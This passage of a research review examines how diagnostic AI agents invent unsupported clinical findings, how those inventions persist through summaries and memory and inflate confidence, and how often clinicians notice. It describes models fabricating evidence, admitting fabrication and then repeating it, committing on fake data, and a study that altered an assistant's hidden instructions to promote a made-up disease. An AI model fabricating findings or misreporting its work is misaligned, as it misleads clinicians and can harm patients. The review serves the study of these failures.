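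The rates don't measure how often a diagnostic agent fabricates evidence. The test covers facts that a model has to remember, whereas an agent can read the patient's record. A model that readily answers "I don't know" to a history question might still invent a finding to support its diagnosis. One could test the four models on the same patients to see whether those that guess more on the recall test also invent more findings.

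### How well each cause applies to diagnostic agents

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 312 papers and company reports and grades the evidence for five hypotheses about how reasoning models come to make unsupported claims.

| Hypothesis | Evidence | Experiment still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked claims build up in long reasoning | Limited or mixed | Start from the same reasoning and vary how much checking follows |
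| Rewards favour answering over abstaining | Supported by several compatible studies | Train copies of one model with different rewards and nothing else changed |
| A claim's relevance outweighs the evidence for it | Limited or mixed | Vary relevance and support separately in the same task |
| Models reuse earlier errors | Direct, but from one deliberate attack on an agent's memory | Insert true and false claims and measure how often ordinary agents reuse them |
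| A model's uncertainty affects whether it checks or abstains | Supported by several studies, with limited evidence that it carries over to new settings | Change only the signal of uncertainty and see what the model does |

Early commitment isn't one of the five hypotheses, although snowballing combines parts of several. The relevance hypothesis most closely matches the invented tenderness, which is highly relevant to appendicitis but has no support in the record. Yu and colleagues point out that the studies behind that hypothesis define relevance and support differently, so their results are hard to combine.

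Here, a proposed cause of invented findings in diagnostic agents is "shown" only if an experiment has varied it in such an agent and counted the findings the agent invented. It is "suggested" if models produce similar false support in other tasks, and "conjectured" if the case for it rests mainly on argument.

| Possible cause | Main evidence | Grade for diagnostic agents |
|---|---|---|
| A stated answer makes agreeing statements more likely | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 invented factors and flights after wrong answers | Suggested |
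| The model fixes its answer before it reasons | Steering produced false support in five small models, but had little effect in GPT-OSS 20B | Conjectured |
| The model leans towards an answer and adjusts facts to fit | 15 models did this without prompting, on between 0.04% and 13.5% of question pairs | Suggested, but probably rare in reasoning models |
| Training on reasoning written backwards teaches the habit | Such training reduced accuracy, but nobody counted false statements | Conjectured |
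| Grading rewards guesses | The incentive follows from the scoring rule, and guessing varies widely between models | Suggested for early diagnoses, conjectured for invented findings |

None of the causes is graded "shown". An experiment could change this by giving an agent the same patient and the same negative scan under two conditions. The agent would write down a diagnosis before seeing the scan in one condition, and would name no disease until it had seen the scan in the other. Researchers would count the findings in its reasoning that have no source in the record. If the agent invented more findings when it wrote down a diagnosis first, the commitment would be the likely cause, since everything else would be the same.

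## How an invented finding reinforces the hypothesis behind it

An agent that invents tenderness over the appendix has made one false statement. The harm grows if the agent later reads that statement as something it observed. The loop would run like this:

1. The agent suspects appendicitis and writes down a finding that fits, though nobody observed it.
2. The finding stays in the agent's context, or passes into a summary or the patient's record.
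3. At a later step, the agent reads it as an observation.
4. The agent becomes more confident in appendicitis.
5. It chooses its next test to confirm appendicitis, and when it writes up the result it may invent something else.

Zhang and colleagues observed a short version of this loop within single answers, where GPT-4 based new false claims on an earlier mistake. In an agent, the false statement can persist beyond the answer that contained it. Most of the evidence covers one step of the loop at a time, and little of it comes from medicine.

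### From 11% to 91%

After the negative scan, the agent in the running example should put the probability of appendicitis at about 11%, or odds of 0.123. Suppose it then writes that the patient has tenderness over the appendix and that the pain began near the navel and moved. Neither finding is in the record. Assume that the two findings, if really observed, would have likelihood ratios of 5 and 4.

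| What the agent counts | Odds | Probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| The history and the negative scan | 0.123 | 11% |
| The same, plus the invented tenderness | 0.61 | 38% |
| The same, plus the invented movement of the pain | 2.46 | 71% |
| The same, plus the moving pain again when it reappears in a summary | 9.8 | 91% |

The two inventions cancel the effect of the scan, returning the agent almost exactly to the 70% it started at. In the last row, the agent also counts two notes about the same pain as two observations, which would be a mistake even if the pain really had moved.

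The inflated figure also affects what the agent does next. At 11%, it should mostly be investigating other diagnoses, for example with a blood test for pancreatitis. At 91%, it might order a white blood cell count to support the case for surgery. Many kinds of inflammation raise that count, so suppose a high value has a likelihood ratio of only 2 for appendicitis. A high count would then move an agent that had invented nothing from 11% to 20%, and this agent from 91% to 95%. This agent has correctly weighed a real blood count, but it is now nearly certain of a diagnosis that the scan made unlikely.

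### Why the invented finding is worth nothing

The ratios of 5 and 4 describe what doctors find when they examine patients. The agent examined nobody, so the relevant event is that the agent wrote the sentence. Call that event $F$, let $D$ mean that the patient has appendicitis, and let $C$ stand for everything the agent had read and written up to that point. The ratio the agent should use is

$$LR = \frac{P(F \mid D, C)}{P(F \mid \text{not } D, C)}$$

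A language model's output depends on $C$ and on some randomness in choosing words. Once $C$ is fixed, the state of the patient's appendix can't affect what the model writes. The numerator and denominator are therefore equal, so the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 11%.

The patient might happen to be tender. This doesn't rescue the inference, because the agent would have been just as likely to write the sentence about a patient with the same record who wasn't. The agent may also be more likely to invent tenderness when a history sounds like appendicitis, but it has already counted the history. (A colleague who saw only the agent's note could learn a little from it, since the note partly reflects that history. They would learn much less than from an examination.)

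### What survives a summary

When a run grows longer than a model can read at once, coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code replace the older history with a summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each new summary builds on the previous one and can only lose more information. A summary could therefore drop the scan report but keep the sentence about tenderness.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) analysed 667 such summaries from an agent that worked in simulated apps. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote them using the standard prompt from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system. A second model then judged whether each entry had a source in the results the agent had received or in the previous summary.

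| Section of the summary | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers (names, numbers and so on) | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending requests from the user | 86.1% |

Most of the unsourced entries were plans and interpretations of the task. Entries that recorded observations nearly always had a source, which is reassuring because "tender over the appendix" would be recorded as an observation. But the 3.4% may undercount inventions because the judge accepted the previous summary as a source, so a finding invented in one summary would count as supported in the next.

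Unsourced entries affected what the agent did. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. Of those entries, 22 had no source and 3 contradicted a result. In one run, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles that the friend had asked for. The summary reduced this to sending the film list, and the agent sent every title it had. When the researchers filtered out unsourced entries, the share of tasks that the agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, so some of the entries probably caused failures. We can't tell from the count alone how many runs would have succeeded without the entry.

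The model copied unsourced decisions and to-dos from one summary to the next less often than the loop suggests. Only 20.5% reappeared in the following summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. Each summary still contained about four because the model kept writing new ones. If diagnostic agents behave similarly, deleting one invented finding won't help for long while the agent still holds the hypothesis that produced it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, "error reproduction", in which an agent rereads its old records and derives a new rule containing the same error. Its evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it.

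Corrections can also be partial. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an episode in which an agent's memory was wrong about which room the agent was in and what a metal pot contained. A new observation contradicted both claims. The next version of the memory corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot, and later the memory was wrong about the room again.

### Scrambled indicators in a trading task

An invented finding that survives does harm only if it affects the agent. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested whether made-up evidence has such an effect, using questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether an asset's price will be higher some weeks from now. Twelve models played an analyst's assistant and could give the client a probability (which Aggarwal counted as committing), search the web, or explain that the outcome was unpredictable.

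The models saw 24 combinations of asset and date, each with four different displays of market data.

| Display | Share of decisions that committed |
|---|---|
| Price and a few basic figures | 24.5% |
| Full panel with real technical indicators | 37.6% |
| Full panel with six indicators swapped for values from an earlier date | 38.3% |
| Full panel with every figure taken from a different date | 36.8% |

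The experiment showed that professional-looking figures, true or not, were enough to make some models commit. Even the real indicators were close to useless for the question, by design, so a model that responded only to information would have declined in every case. The models had no way to detect the swaps, so the result doesn't show a failure to spot fakes. In a separate run with seven models, commitment rose from 0% with no indicators to 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven. A diagnostic agent that keeps adding invented findings to its notes might show the same pattern.

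The effect varied widely between models, and three Claude models account for most of the average effect. Claude Sonnet 5 committed in 4.2% of cases with the basic figures, 62.5% with the real panel and 70.8% with the scrambled one. Four models never committed, although one of them mostly gave unreadable answers, and three committed nearly every time regardless of what they were given.

Commitment also rose without much change in stated belief. In a larger set of 40 cases, the share of models that committed rose from 6.5% with the bare question to 54.0% with a full panel, while the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. This complicates the fourth step of the loop, because an agent might act on invented evidence while reporting almost the same confidence as before. A log of its probabilities would then be of little use as a warning.

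In a more encouraging variation, the panel visibly belonged to a different asset, and commitment fell to 3.5%. The models could reject evidence that was plainly about something else, but an invented finding about the right patient would pass that check. Aggarwal also supplied all the figures, so the models were reacting to someone else's inventions. How one such commitment spreads through an agent's later steps is left to future work.

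### Whether contradiction makes models invent more

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MedBench v5*, come closest to following invented findings through a medical case. They took 90 cases and wrote eight versions of each. One version was unchanged, and the others used one or more of three disruptions:

- **Omission** removes key evidence, such as a laboratory result.
- **Contradiction** adds a statement that conflicts with the rest of the case, such as a positive hepatitis B marker for a patient whose markers are negative.
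- **Delay** holds back laboratory or imaging results until a later turn.

A judge model then listed the factual claims in each reply and marked those that the information released so far didn't support. The team calculated eight measures from these marks. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and task type, covering seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6.

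| Measure | Unchanged case | Contradiction only | Omission and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the reply that the model made up | 10% | 9% | 13% |
| Factual claims without support | 13% | 11% | 15% |
| Unsupported claims that reappear in later turns | 16% | 18% | 33% |
| Opportunities in which the model reuses an unsupported claim as a premise | 12% | 6% | 18% |
| Items of final evidence without support | 8% | 6% | 9% |
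| Critical evidence that the model leaves out | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| Unsupported claims that the model withdraws when a contradiction exposes them | 100% | 80% | 62% |
| Contradictions that lead the model to invent something new | 0% | 3% | 6% |

Models made unsupported claims about as often in disrupted cases as in ordinary ones (first two rows), but missing and delayed evidence doubled the share of those claims that persisted (third row).

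Adding a contradiction produced slightly fewer unsupported claims, which counts against the idea that contradiction itself triggers fabrication. Only 3% of contradictions led to a new invention. Models also reused unsupported claims half as often, perhaps because an obvious conflict made them more careful. A better explanation might be that models invent details at a fairly steady rate, and that circumstances determine which inventions last.

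The contradictions in this benchmark are stray false statements that conflict with the rest of the case, and most of the models noticed almost all of them. They differ somewhat from a negative scan, which contradicts a diagnosis the model has already proposed. The delay condition is closer to that situation, because the model forms a view before it sees the results. With delay alone, six of the nine combinations showed no new inventions in response to contradictions, but the other three showed rates of 22% to 30%. Those percentages may be based on very few contradictions, but they leave open the possibility that late evidence leads some models to invent explanations.

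Ding and colleagues argue that early hallucinations become entrenched errors mainly because the agent fails to notice contradictions and update the diagnosis. Their evidence is that both problems get worse under similar conditions, which is suggestive but doesn't show that one causes the other. The fifth row also counts against a strong version of this claim, because with omission and delay, the share of unsupported claims that persisted from turn to turn doubled, but the share of final evidence that lacked support rose by only about one percentage point.

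All of these numbers depend on the judge, which counted a claim as unsupported if the claim conflicted with the reference answer. The measures therefore include some mistakes as well as fabricated findings. The team compared automatic scores with human ratings for 440 answers from another part of the benchmark and found a correlation of only 0.26, but they report no similar check for the hallucination measures.

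### Early notes and later tests

A finding written by one agent can also influence later agents. In *Ask WhAI*, the agents shared one medical record in the simulated case of a child with sudden psychiatric symptoms. Each wrote a note after seeing the patient, and later agents read it. Early notes strongly influenced those agents even when later evidence contradicted the notes, and hiding the notes weakened the effect. *Ask WhAI* reports this as a general observation and gives no figure for the size of the effect.

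To measure the effect of order, the study sent the child to a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist in all six possible orders, three times each, and recorded how strongly each agent believed that an infection had caused the symptoms. A paediatrician's belief rose significantly after a rheumatologist's visits, but not after the neurologist's or psychiatrist's when those came first. The notes may not fully explain this, because specialists could also request tests, so changing the order could give the next agent different results.

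Two details are closer to fabrication. The neurologist agent kept citing a 2008 study as a refutation of the infection hypothesis, although the study doesn't support that claim. And when the researchers tried to shift the agents' assumptions, several approaches had little effect, but an article they had made up and attributed to the American Academy of Pediatrics changed the agents' beliefs about the diagnosis. These results come from only one synthetic patient, though, and from GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

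The last step of the loop, the choice of the next test, has the least direct evidence. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a "self-reinforcing error," in which an agent acts on a stored conclusion and so generates observations that seem to confirm it. If a service times out a few times, the agent may store the conclusion that the service has failed, avoid it from then on, and never find out that it is working again. Similarly, a diagnostic agent might never order the blood test that would reveal pancreatitis. In Xiao and Yu's search experiment, a wrong hypothesis affected what an agent found, but the experiment involved no invented finding.

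Errors early in a run would have the most time to do this kind of damage. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced chains of hallucinations in agents that search the web and write reports. For the systems from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that set off later ones came in the first third of the run. Some of this skew is unavoidable, since more steps follow an early error and could build on it.

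### Admitting the error and repeating it

One might hope that pointing out an invention would be enough to stop the loop. Jadad (2026), in *AI Knows What's Wrong But Cannot Fix It*, reports many cases where it wasn't. Jadad held long conversations with seven well-known AI systems about a child's skin condition, a large investment and answers for a published interview. A conversation showed what the paper calls "helicoid dynamics" if it went through five stages in order:

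1. The model makes an error of a known type, such as inventing details.
2. The human names the error.
3. The model describes the error accurately.
4. It proposes a way to correct it.
5. It makes the same kind of error again, usually in more sophisticated language.

All seven systems did this. In the interview task, one model wrote detailed stories about Jadad's life without using the tools that could have retrieved real information. When challenged, it admitted this ("I fabricated experiential details") and then proposed a new procedure. Across ten rounds of correction, it alternated between inventing material and handing the work back.

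The medical conversation is less relevant than it sounds, because the model failed to use decisive evidence by keeping too many hypotheses open rather than protecting one. The child's lesion had shrunk while she used an antifungal cream, which pointed clearly to a fungal infection. The model agreed that this answered the question but kept listing other diagnoses through six rounds of correction.

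This is a qualitative case series, so its conclusions should be modest. One investigator, who expected the pattern, ran all the conversations, decided when a model had made an error and applied the coding. The wording of the initial instructions varied somewhat between systems, there was no comparison group, and the published excerpts are reconstructions that preserve the key statements. The study shows that models can describe an error accurately and then repeat it, but not how often they do. When Jadad asked for a cause, the models' answers attributed the errors to their training. That explanation is also generated text and may be as unreliable as the rest.

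An admission might not help because it adds a sentence to the context without removing the invented details, so the next reply can still draw on them. Jadad found that giving the model a demanding problem with real constraints worked better than criticism, but this finding also rests on a few conversations.

### What could break the loop

A reader who doesn't share the agent's history could catch an invented finding. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that models can partly play this role for themselves. They planted a wrong step in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and told the model to check its work. In some conditions they also repeated the wrong step word for word as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the model's memory.

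Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the arithmetic errors when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but flagged 87% of them when they also appeared as memory. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 53% to 93%. The improvement was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, though not for gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model that already flagged 77%. Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections of the wrong step. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so flagging more errors didn't necessarily mean better answers.

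The models were more likely to challenge a claim stored in memory, but they had been told to look for errors, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the third step of the loop. When Chen and colleagues told models to trust an outside claim without verifying it, their usual resistance to wrong claims disappeared. An agent's situation is closer to that one, because it normally receives its summary as background for the next step. The models could also check 5 × 16 without any other source, whereas nobody can check tenderness without the patient's record, so a fresh reader who gets only the agent's summary will inherit the invented finding.

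Another remedy is to show the agent the original scan again, which should help if a summary has dropped the result. But if the agent has already counted the scan, seeing it again adds no information, just as seeing the invented pain again adds none. An agent at 71% that wrongly counted the scan a second time would return to about 11%, but only because two errors had cancelled out. The same mistake would take an agent from 91% to 34%. It would be safer to discard the agent's own notes and recalculate from the results that the scaffold supplied.

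The evidence for stating the contradiction explicitly is somewhat better, since doing so changed the agents' beliefs in *Ask WhAI*. That seems to conflict with the helicoid conversations, where explicit criticism achieved little, but the content of the criticism may explain the difference. "This is confabulation" gives only the type of error, so the model still has to work out what to change, whereas "Your note lists tenderness, but nobody has examined the abdomen" identifies a line to delete and the reason. One could test this by planting the same invented finding in an agent's notes, giving half the runs each kind of correction, and checking whether the finding still appears in the final diagnosis.

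## How often medical models invent findings, and whether clinicians notice

The harm from invented findings depends on how often models produce them and how often readers notice and remove them before a doctor acts on them. Published rates of unsupported content in ordinary medical tasks range from under 2% to nearly 50%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted.

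Some teams count the sentences that contain an error, while others count the responses that contain at least one. Suppose each of the $n$ statements in a response has the same probability $p$ of being unsupported, and errors occur independently. Then

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1% and there are 50 statements, this comes to about 39%, so one could truthfully report the same model's hallucination rate as either 1% or 39%.

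### Eleven models on seven tasks

Researchers gave 11 models seven medical tasks. The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the seven general-purpose models and 51.3% for the four models with special medical training.

These figures don't measure how often the models invented findings, because they include other errors. The team counted a response as a hallucination if it was factually wrong, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative evidence, in a way that could alter a clinical decision. A pneumonia diagnosis that didn't fit the laboratory results would count, even if the model invented nothing. Four of the seven tasks involved no patient. In those, models had to match articles in PubMed, an index of medical research, with their titles or links, so an error was a made-up reference.

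In the other three tasks, a model had to judge a randomly chosen answer that the question presented as correct, recognise that every option was wrong, or handle a nonsensical question. Judging the randomly chosen answer comes closest to defending a hypothesis, because the model also has to justify its verdict. But the medians pool all seven tasks, so they don't show how models did on that one alone.

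The models with medical training hallucinated more. The researchers conclude that broad knowledge and reasoning ability protect against hallucination better than specialised training does. That may be right, but some of the medical models were adapted from Meta's early Llama models, so the medical group may have done worse because it started from weaker models. A fair test would compare one model before and after medical training.

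Some specialised models' answers seem to depend very little on the patient. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), BianCang diagnosed "Feiwei disease" in 42 of its 60 responses, including for a patient with kidney disease and another with metastatic breast cancer. HuatuoGPT-2 prescribed the same herbal decoction in 32 of its 60 responses.

In the same study, GPT-5 made a different kind of error, called "case expansion", in which it kept to the case but added details. For the patient with kidney disease, it added atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and a history related to blood-thinning drugs. These invented details are harder to spot than a wildly wrong diagnosis because both are common in people with kidney disease. But GPT-5 wasn't defending its diagnosis, because nothing had contradicted it.

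In the study of 11 models, telling a model to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models, the share of answers without hallucinations rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. Physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge. For example, a model might treat a symptom that began after a patient started a drug as the reason the drug was prescribed. Extra medical facts would do little to prevent such errors, which might be another reason the specialised models did no better.

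*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) is much more critical of step-by-step reasoning. The way it counts hallucinations may explain part of the disagreement. It counts a response as hallucinated if any claim in it is medically false or unsupported by the patient's text, and a model that writes out its reasoning makes more claims. Step-by-step reasoning could therefore improve the answers while increasing the share of responses that contain an invented detail.

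### Invented details in notes and record summaries

Clinical notes and summaries provide better evidence about invented findings, because a reviewer can check each statement against a source. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had clinicians check sentences from notes that models wrote under 18 experimental set-ups. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated IP Insights, a tool from the medical-records company Epic that summarises patients' records, across a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results of that evaluation.

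Two other projects counted whole documents. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers a tool that advises clinicians in African primary care. The medical information service epocrates reports on a Stanford pilot in which doctors gave detailed feedback on summaries a model had drafted overnight.

| Text | What reviewers counted | Who judged it | Invented or unsupported |
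|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | Sentences | Clinicians | 1.47% of 12,999 |
| Hospital record summaries | Small units of content, roughly one fact each | An automated detector | 11.79% of 40,452 |
| Primary-care advice | Whole responses | Evaluators | 3.4% of 1,469 |
| Stanford summaries | Whole summaries | Doctors in the pilot | 2% of 100 |

The headline "Twelve Percent of Time" is misleading because the 12% is the share of individual facts flagged. The 671 summaries contained about 60 facts each, so the detector flagged about seven per summary. If the errors were spread evenly, almost every summary would contain at least one.

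The reliability of the 12% figure depends on the detector. Bodanki and colleagues developed it on 30 summaries, then compared it with physicians' judgments of 295 facts in five others. It agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of the facts, or all but nine. If the detector made errors at the same rate elsewhere, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, or about 15% if all were misses. Five summaries is also a very small sample, because errors within a summary are likely to be related. The flagged facts, which Yesil Science calls "fabricated", could also include garbled versions of real details, such as the date of an operation.

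On average, the tool used only 5.8% of each patient's available notes, so a summary might include an invented symptom and omit a scan that contradicts it. The summaries also changed from one run to the next. When the researchers generated 385 of them a second time, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

The 1.47% hallucination rate for the clinical notes is per sentence, which implies a chance of about 36% that a note of 30 sentences contains at least one hallucination. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of the hallucinations were significant, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or management. Respan, a software vendor, reports that 20% of them were in the plan section of the note, which determines what doctors order next. The notes came from an experiment, and TORTUS, which sells software for writing clinical notes, has built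 the resulting safety system into its product.

The primary-care study is the most useful for separating invented findings from other errors, because its reviewers sorted the 50 responses by cause:

- In 14, the tool misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. For example, it took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision when the clinician had meant "fair general condition".
- In eight, it contradicted the clinician's notes.
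- In eight, it misjudged a measurement, such as an oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.
- In the other 20, the evaluators hadn't explained the problem clearly enough to classify it.

One of the eight "contradictions" was an invented finding. The tool stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the clinician's note didn't mention hydration. An invented normal finding is easy to overlook because it doesn't sound alarming. It could still do harm, because a clinician who suspects dehydration may not check for it after reading that someone has already ruled it out.

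Unless the reviewers misclassified some responses, invented findings of this kind can appear only among the contradictions or the unexplained errors, so at most 28 of the 1,469 responses (1.9%) contain one.

Stanford doctors reported made-up content in about two summaries out of 100, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly seven facts per summary that the detector flagged for the hospital tool. Differences between the tools may explain part of the gap. Labeling explains another part, because the Stanford doctors recorded factual mistakes separately, at 20%. The doctors also reported only what they noticed, while the detector checked every fact.

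In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians marked 75 of 208 summaries as negative, and the reviewers who sorted their comments used a single label for "hallucination or erroneous information". That label would cover both a misreported blood test and one that nobody performed, so a count under it doesn't show how often findings were invented.

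### Invented findings in image reports

*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) reviews reports that contain invented structures and measurements. How often this happens is harder to measure in imaging reports than in notes. A reviewer can search a record for the word "tenderness", but someone has to reread the scan to judge whether a lesion exists, and radiologists sometimes disagree.

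*MRI2Rep* (2026) gave two radiologists that task with liver MRI scans. They saw 100 cases in random order, 40 with a report by the model and 60 with the original report, and didn't know which was which or how many of each to expect. One accepted 75% of the model's reports and the other 70%. They accepted 95% and 100% of the originals.

The originals provide a human baseline, which most of the studies of notes lack. The gap of 20 to 30 percentage points is large, but a radiologist might reject a report because it missed a tumour, misdescribed one or invented one. Only invented tumours are relevant here, and the acceptance rates don't separate them from the other errors.

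A model that reports a tumour where there is none may have misread something visible rather than invented a finding. Of the model's false positives, 34.1% came from patients who had already had an ablation, a treatment that destroys a tumour in place. Treated tissue can still light up on a scan and look like an active tumour, and a junior radiologist might make the same mistake. The written report can't show whether the model misread the scan or invented the tumour, because it would be identical in both cases.

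If one model reads the scans and passes its report to a diagnostic agent, any lesion the first model invents reaches the agent as a test result. The agent isn't fabricating anything when it cites the lesion, because the lesion is in the report. Comparing the agent's statements with the record would therefore not reveal the error.

### False details planted in a case

In a 2025 study, researchers planted false details in 300 short case descriptions and gave the descriptions to six models. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* quotes the study's conclusion that the models were "highly susceptible to adversarial hallucination attacks", meaning they often accepted the false detail and elaborated on it.

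A later study, which Respan also describes, put the rate for GPT-5 at 65%. A prompt designed to prevent the error lowered the rate to 7.67%. Both figures are too far from the hospital rates for a difference between models to explain the gap. Every case in these experiments contained a planted false detail, whereas most real notes contain none, so the 65% is the chance of failing given a false detail and can't be used to estimate how often false details turn up.

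Feng and colleagues also planted misleading findings, but measured how these changed a diagnosis. A study of how models elaborate on planted findings measures something closer to the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues saw in GPT-4, where one false statement led to others. A model fabricates evidence when it adds to a planted detail, but not when it only repeats the detail, which was in the text it received. If a case mentioned a made-up blood test, for instance, the model might add a value for it or claim that the patient's rash was consistent with the result.

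The size of the drop suggests that GPT-5 could often tell that the false detail was suspect but didn't say so unless prompted. Chen and colleagues' models similarly challenged claims in memory after being told to look for errors. But a model warned about false details may also start to doubt true ones, especially rare diseases and unfamiliar tests. Testing this would require including cases with a real but obscure detail and counting how often the prompt makes the model reject it.

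### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Clinicians notice some hallucinations. In a global survey of 70 clinicians by the team that compared the 11 models, 91.8% said they had encountered medical hallucinations, and 84.7% thought these could harm patients.

The survey doesn't measure what share of errors clinicians notice, because a clinician who believed every invented finding they read would report having encountered none. It also doesn't measure how often models invent findings, since one hallucination in a year of daily use is enough for a "yes". People who have had trouble with AI may be more willing to answer the survey. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70, so the two questions must have had different numbers of respondents.

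To measure how often people notice, researchers need to know where the errors are. Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), at Lille University Hospital and elsewhere, arranged this in *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis*. The Japanese writer 山下 (2026), in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？*, describes the experiment:

1. The researchers altered the hidden instructions of a diagnostic assistant so that it would name "neurocadmiumatosis", a disease they had made up, as the most likely diagnosis.
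2. They recruited 41 doctors, some at hospitals and some online, to diagnose patients from brain MRI scans.
3. They compared the doctors' diagnoses before and after a conversation with the assistant, and recorded how confident the doctors were in each.

The assistant presented the invented disease as the most likely diagnosis, and 18 of the 41 doctors (44%) put it on their own list of possible diagnoses. The article's headline, that 44% of trainees trusted the disease, overstates this result. Of the 18, 15 kept the correct diagnosis in first place and put the invented one second or third. Their median confidence in the invented disease was 37%, compared with 80% for their first choice.

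The assistant also raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 52% to 61%, and those who accepted the invented disease improved as much as those who rejected it. An extra disease on a list can still do harm, for example by leading to an unnecessary test for cadmium poisoning.

Of the 26 doctors with six months of neuroradiology training or less, 18 (69%) accepted the disease, while none of the 15 with more training did. With only 15 people in that group, the true rate for doctors with more training could still be as high as about one in five. A study of ten readers and 100 chest images similarly concluded that "expertise may serve as a safeguard against persuasive but incorrect rationales", according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

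Experience may not give the same protection against invented findings. An experienced neuroradiologist can reject neurocadmiumatosis because no such disease exists. But tenderness over the appendix is a common finding, and when a model invents it, a doctor can't tell from experience that nobody pressed on the patient's abdomen. An expert might even find a note reporting it more convincing than a beginner would, because tenderness is expected in appendicitis. To catch the error, the doctor has to check the record or examine the patient.

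Doctors can rely on a model's wrong answers even when they have its sources to hand. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions with help from a model that cited passages from its sources. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the answers and citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when it was wrong. The study left out questions on which the model cited more than five passages, so the physicians had less to read than they sometimes would in practice.

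Good writing seems to make the problem worse. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which well-structured abstracts persuaded acute care physicians to act on fabricated research. Like the made-up disease, the fabricated research consisted of false general claims, which a doctor could in principle look up.

The best evidence from routine work is a pilot with 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents changed a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries than of physician-written ones. The attending physicians who then reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones.

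The residents probably missed some errors, because the drafts with fewer changes also had more errors. Light editing alone would be weak evidence of this, since a well-written draft needs fewer changes. The attending physicians caught at least some of the errors the residents missed, but nobody knows how many both groups missed. The attending physicians may have caught them partly because of their experience, or because reviewing the summary was their task.

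Among the users of the Epic tool that Bodanki and colleagues surveyed, 97.8% found it easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little checking. That is still a large share for a tool whose summaries contained about seven flagged facts each. The doctor remains responsible for checking. What's Up Doc's *Pays-Bas : une généraliste sanctionnée pour son usage imprudent de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a Dutch general practitioner received a disciplinary warning for sharing personal data with ChatGPT and for giving incorrect medical advice, which was partly due to inadequate checking of its answers.

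### Counting the inventions that defend a diagnosis

Measuring how often models invent findings to protect a diagnosis requires dividing by the number of times a real result counted against the model's working diagnosis. All these rates instead divide by sentences, facts or responses, most of which were produced when nothing had contradicted the model.

The share of all findings that are invented can be very different from how often an agent invents findings to defend a contradicted diagnosis. Suppose 1,000 agent runs each state 60 findings. A test contradicts the agent's diagnosis in 100 of the runs, and in half of those the agent invents one finding to defend it. Only 50 of the 60,000 findings, or 0.08%, are then invented, even though the agent invented evidence in 50% of the runs where a test contradicted it. A tool could also invent 12% of its facts without defending a diagnosis, for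 example by filling gaps in a patient's history with typical details.

The 3% that Ding and colleagues report is a share of contradictions, which is a better denominator, but most of those contradictions weren't test results that went against a diagnosis the model had already given.

Even with the right denominator, a study would need a comparison, because a model that invents details at a steady rate will sometimes do so after a negative scan by coincidence. The quantity of interest is a difference:

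$$\Delta = P(\text{invented support} \mid \text{contradictory result}) - P(\text{invented support} \mid \text{neutral result})$$

"Invented support" means at least one finding that favours the working diagnosis and has no source. Researchers should run the agent on the same patient cases twice, changing only whether the test result at a given step supports or contradicts the diagnosis. They should also count invented findings that go against the diagnosis. If those became just as common after a negative scan, the scan would be making the agent less reliable in general, and the invented support would not show that the agent was defending its diagnosis.

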